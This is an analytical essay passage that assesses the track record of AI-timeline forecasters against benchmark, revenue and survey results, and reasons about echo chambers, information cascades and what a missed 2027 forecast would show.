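The best test of the timeline community's own forecasts is the website AI Digest's survey about 2025. Epoch AI reviewed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most of the 421 respondents were early in their careers. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Such views are common among AI safety researchers, though the review did not report where respondents lived.

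| What they forecast | Latest figure, including OpenAI's o3 model | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| FrontierMath (extremely hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, where 1 matches human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
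| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

These respondents' forecasts were too high on software problems and public concern, about right on two benchmarks, and too low on the other two and on revenue. A community that merely exaggerated would have been too high on nearly everything. In 2022, many forum users said they deferred to Ajeya Cotra's AI timelines. She came third out of 421, so at least in her case they had chosen a good forecaster.

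*AI 2027*, the scenario from Kokotajlo's group in Berkeley, also included forecasts for 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own work in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* and estimated that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as they had predicted. They had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 85% by mid-2025, but it was 74.5%. They had also expected one company to lead its rivals by three to nine months, but the lead was two months at most. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than they had forecast, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

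By July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo had raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%. The following month, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* recorded another wrong prediction. In the scenario, China's government brings the country's AI projects together by mid-2026, and the team thought it would have heard if this had happened.

The group then erred in the other direction. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's study of Anthropic that AI was already speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had implied a less than 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

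The heads of AI companies have a worse record on their boldest claims. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions and counted one hit, the gold medal at the mathematics olympiad. The misses included predictions by Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, by Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and by Dario Amodei about AI writing 90% of code. But the site chooses "the loudest public predictions", which are probably bolder than most, so one in five is not a fair estimate of how often these people are right.

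Aschenbrenner's record is better so far. *Situational Awareness, a two-year scorecard* (2026) rates three of his eight major predictions as on track and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. The other four are open or too early to grade.

### Comparing like with like

Comparing the tournament's forecasts with those from the AI Digest survey would be unfair. The superforecasters gave the olympiad result a 2.3% chance in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The survey's respondents had seen two more years of progress and had to forecast only one year ahead.

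Todd's comparison is fairer because it scored every group against the same 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress even more than AI experts did. Someone who expected what company leaders predicted for the next six months to happen in six to 18 months would have done well. Readers accused Todd of believing company hype when he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, but his own figures for the end of 2026 were also too low.

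Two groups of insiders who knew the field well both overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark. Both forecasts started from a score of about 72%. Survey respondents expected the score to rise 16 points over the year, but it rose nine. The *AI 2027* team expected a rise of 13 points by the middle of the year, but the score rose less than three.

Epoch AI also used the survey to compare people with different AI timelines who answered the same questions at the same time. Those who expected machines to do every task by 2030 made bolder forecasts about benchmarks than those who expected this later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Those with longer timelines did slightly better, though the difference was small enough to be chance. The community's record therefore gives some reason to trust it over superforecasters on the next year or two of AI, but no reason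 to trust its members with the shortest timelines over the rest.

### What one success is worth

Jennifer Lackey judges an echo chamber by the reliability of what circulates in it, so she would presumably count a long record of accuracy strongly in a community's favour. But one accurate forecast is weak evidence of how people reached it.

In the earlier example about quitting a PhD, researchers who pooled their clues were right 97% of the time, and those in a cascade were right about 75% of the time. Suppose you think a community is equally likely to have pooled its evidence or formed a cascade, and then its forecast comes true. A correct forecast is only about 1.3 times as likely from pooling as from a cascade (97/75), so your confidence that the community pooled its evidence should rise from 50% to 56%.

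It is tempting to count every member who was right. If 20 people made the forecast and you treated them as 20 separate successes, you would multiply the odds by 1.3 twenty times and finish more than 99% sure that they had pooled their evidence. But people in a cascade are all right together or all wrong together, so the 20 correct forecasts amount to one success. The community needs to be right about many unrelated questions:

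| Unrelated questions the community has got right, with no misses | Chance that it pooled its evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 56% |
| 2 | 63% |
| 5 | 78% |
| 10 | 93% |

Most questions about AI are related. AI solved Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis within three months of each other, and anyone who expected AI to become very good at mathematics would have been right about both. The four AI questions in the 2022 tournament were also related, because all four depended largely on how fast language models improved. The result of any one question favours the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters' by between two and four to one. Multiplying each group's four probabilities together and comparing the products gives about 65 to 1, but this assumes the questions were unrelated. The right figure for all four is probably much closer to the figure for a single question.

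The AI Digest survey shows shared errors directly. If 421 people had made unrelated mistakes about revenue, their errors should mostly have cancelled out, but their median was barely half the true figure. Many of those who explained their forecasts had assumed that past growth of two to three times a year would continue, but revenue grew nearly fivefold. On Cybench, many thought that companies would avoid publishing high scores because skill at hacking would bring unwelcome scrutiny. The respondents may have made these mistakes because they thought alike, without copying one another.

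Forecasters can also be accurate without understanding the subject. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the tournament's participants with two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A newcomer to the community who extended every trend without reading the arguments might therefore have a respectable record.

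The participants' median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, as should happen when people make different mistakes. A community could test itself the same way. If the median of its members' forecasts is hardly more accurate than a typical member's, their errors are probably correlated, even if nobody remembers copying anyone.

### Mathematics, software and everything else

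A proof is unusually easy to check. Several programs could confirm all 17 million lines of the Riemann proof within about a day of its release. But no program can confirm that a hospital manager made the right staffing decision, and the answer may not be clear for years. This matters for AI timelines because developers can train AI most easily on tasks where they can tell at once whether it succeeded.

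The same caution applies to software, where AI outscored the human experts on RE-Bench in 2025 without automating AI research. Epoch AI points out that the benchmark's tasks are "clean", with quick feedback and little going on at the same time, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code.

People can therefore agree about benchmarks and disagree by decades about AGI. Epoch AI's example is Eli Lifland, who had a median date of around 2031 at the time, and Ege Erdil, who argues that AGI is decades away. A crucial difference between them is how much they think we can learn from benchmark scores about progress towards AI that can do everything. If Erdil expected scores to rise as quickly as Lifland did, we can't use rapidly rising scores to judge which of them is right.

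Mayland's forecasts show the same split, since he was well above the LEAP panel on mathematics but well below it on driverless cars. The median expert thought driverless cars would provide 7.3% of ride-hailing trips in the United States in 2027, and Mayland said 2.2%. He compares AI to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly, because companies must build the cars and win over regulators one city at a time. He also mentions Moravec's paradox, that tasks hard for people are often easy for machines, and the reverse. If that holds, an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis may be little help in predicting when a robot will be able to clear out a garage.

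Revenue is the best evidence against this caution. Customers pay for AI because they find it useful, and the survey's respondents underestimated how much they would pay by nearly half, despite being more optimistic about AI than almost anyone. But revenue of $30 billion a year is tiny compared with the world's total wages, and companies can earn a great deal from software and office work while most other jobs stay mostly unchanged.

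Even the AI Futures Project treats automating research and automating everything else as separate events. In their November forecasts, Lifland and colleagues gave a lower probability to AI that could do all white-collar work before 2028 than to a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Neither milestone includes physical work such as plumbing or nursing. Anyone who expects automated research to lead quickly to everything else should treat success in mathematics and software as stronger evidence for early AGI than Erdil would. But that expectation is part of the disagreement, and the forecasts settled so far do not test it.

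### What a missed date would show

If the superhuman AI researcher has not arrived by the end of 2027, critics will probably say that the community was an echo chamber all along. Whether the miss supports them depends first on how confident the forecast was. If "probably" meant 60%, the forecasters gave a miss a 40% chance, while a sceptic who gave the researcher a 10% chance of arriving gave a miss a 90% chance. After a miss, someone who had trusted both equally should put about 31% of their trust in the forecasters' estimate and 69% in the sceptic's. If the researcher does arrive in 2027, they should put about 86% in the forecasters' estimate.

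So a miss would count against the forecast, but we would learn little from it about why the forecast was wrong. An epistemic bubble, a cascade or a mistake in a model could each produce a date that is too early. A delay caused by a deliberate slowdown would not count as a miss, because the November forecasts assume no such slowdown.

The superforecasters of 2022 had excellent records and spent months discussing the questions with people who disagreed, yet they gave a 2.3% chance to something that happened three years later. Hardly anyone concludes from this that superforecasters are an echo chamber. Critics who would call Berkeley an echo chamber because of a single miss should explain why they don't say the same of the superforecasters.

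An echo chamber is defined by how its members treat outsiders, so judging whether a community is one requires evidence of that treatment. Two communities could publish the same forecast and both be wrong by ten years, even though one had answered its critics and the other had taught newcomers to ignore them. If the forecast turned out to be right, members of the second community would still never have learned to answer an objection.

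Forecasters' response to a mistake reveals more about their openness than the mistake itself. When METR's findings contradicted their model, Lifland and colleagues published possible reasons why the model had been wrong and asked readers to correct any errors in the new analysis. This is some evidence of openness, but admitting to having been too cautious about AI is easier when everyone around you is becoming more excited about it. They will face a harder test if progress slows and they have to explain why they moved so far towards 2027 based on one report.

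Mowshowitz has made that test easier to apply to his own forecast. He puts the chance of the superhuman AI researcher arriving in 2027 at slightly under 50%, worries that some people are overreacting to METR's report, and warns against any plan that fails if the crucial events take longer. He also wrote that he would be surprised but not shocked if nobody slows AI down and nothing close to such a researcher exists by the end of 2028. If that happens, readers can check whether he treats it as a surprise.
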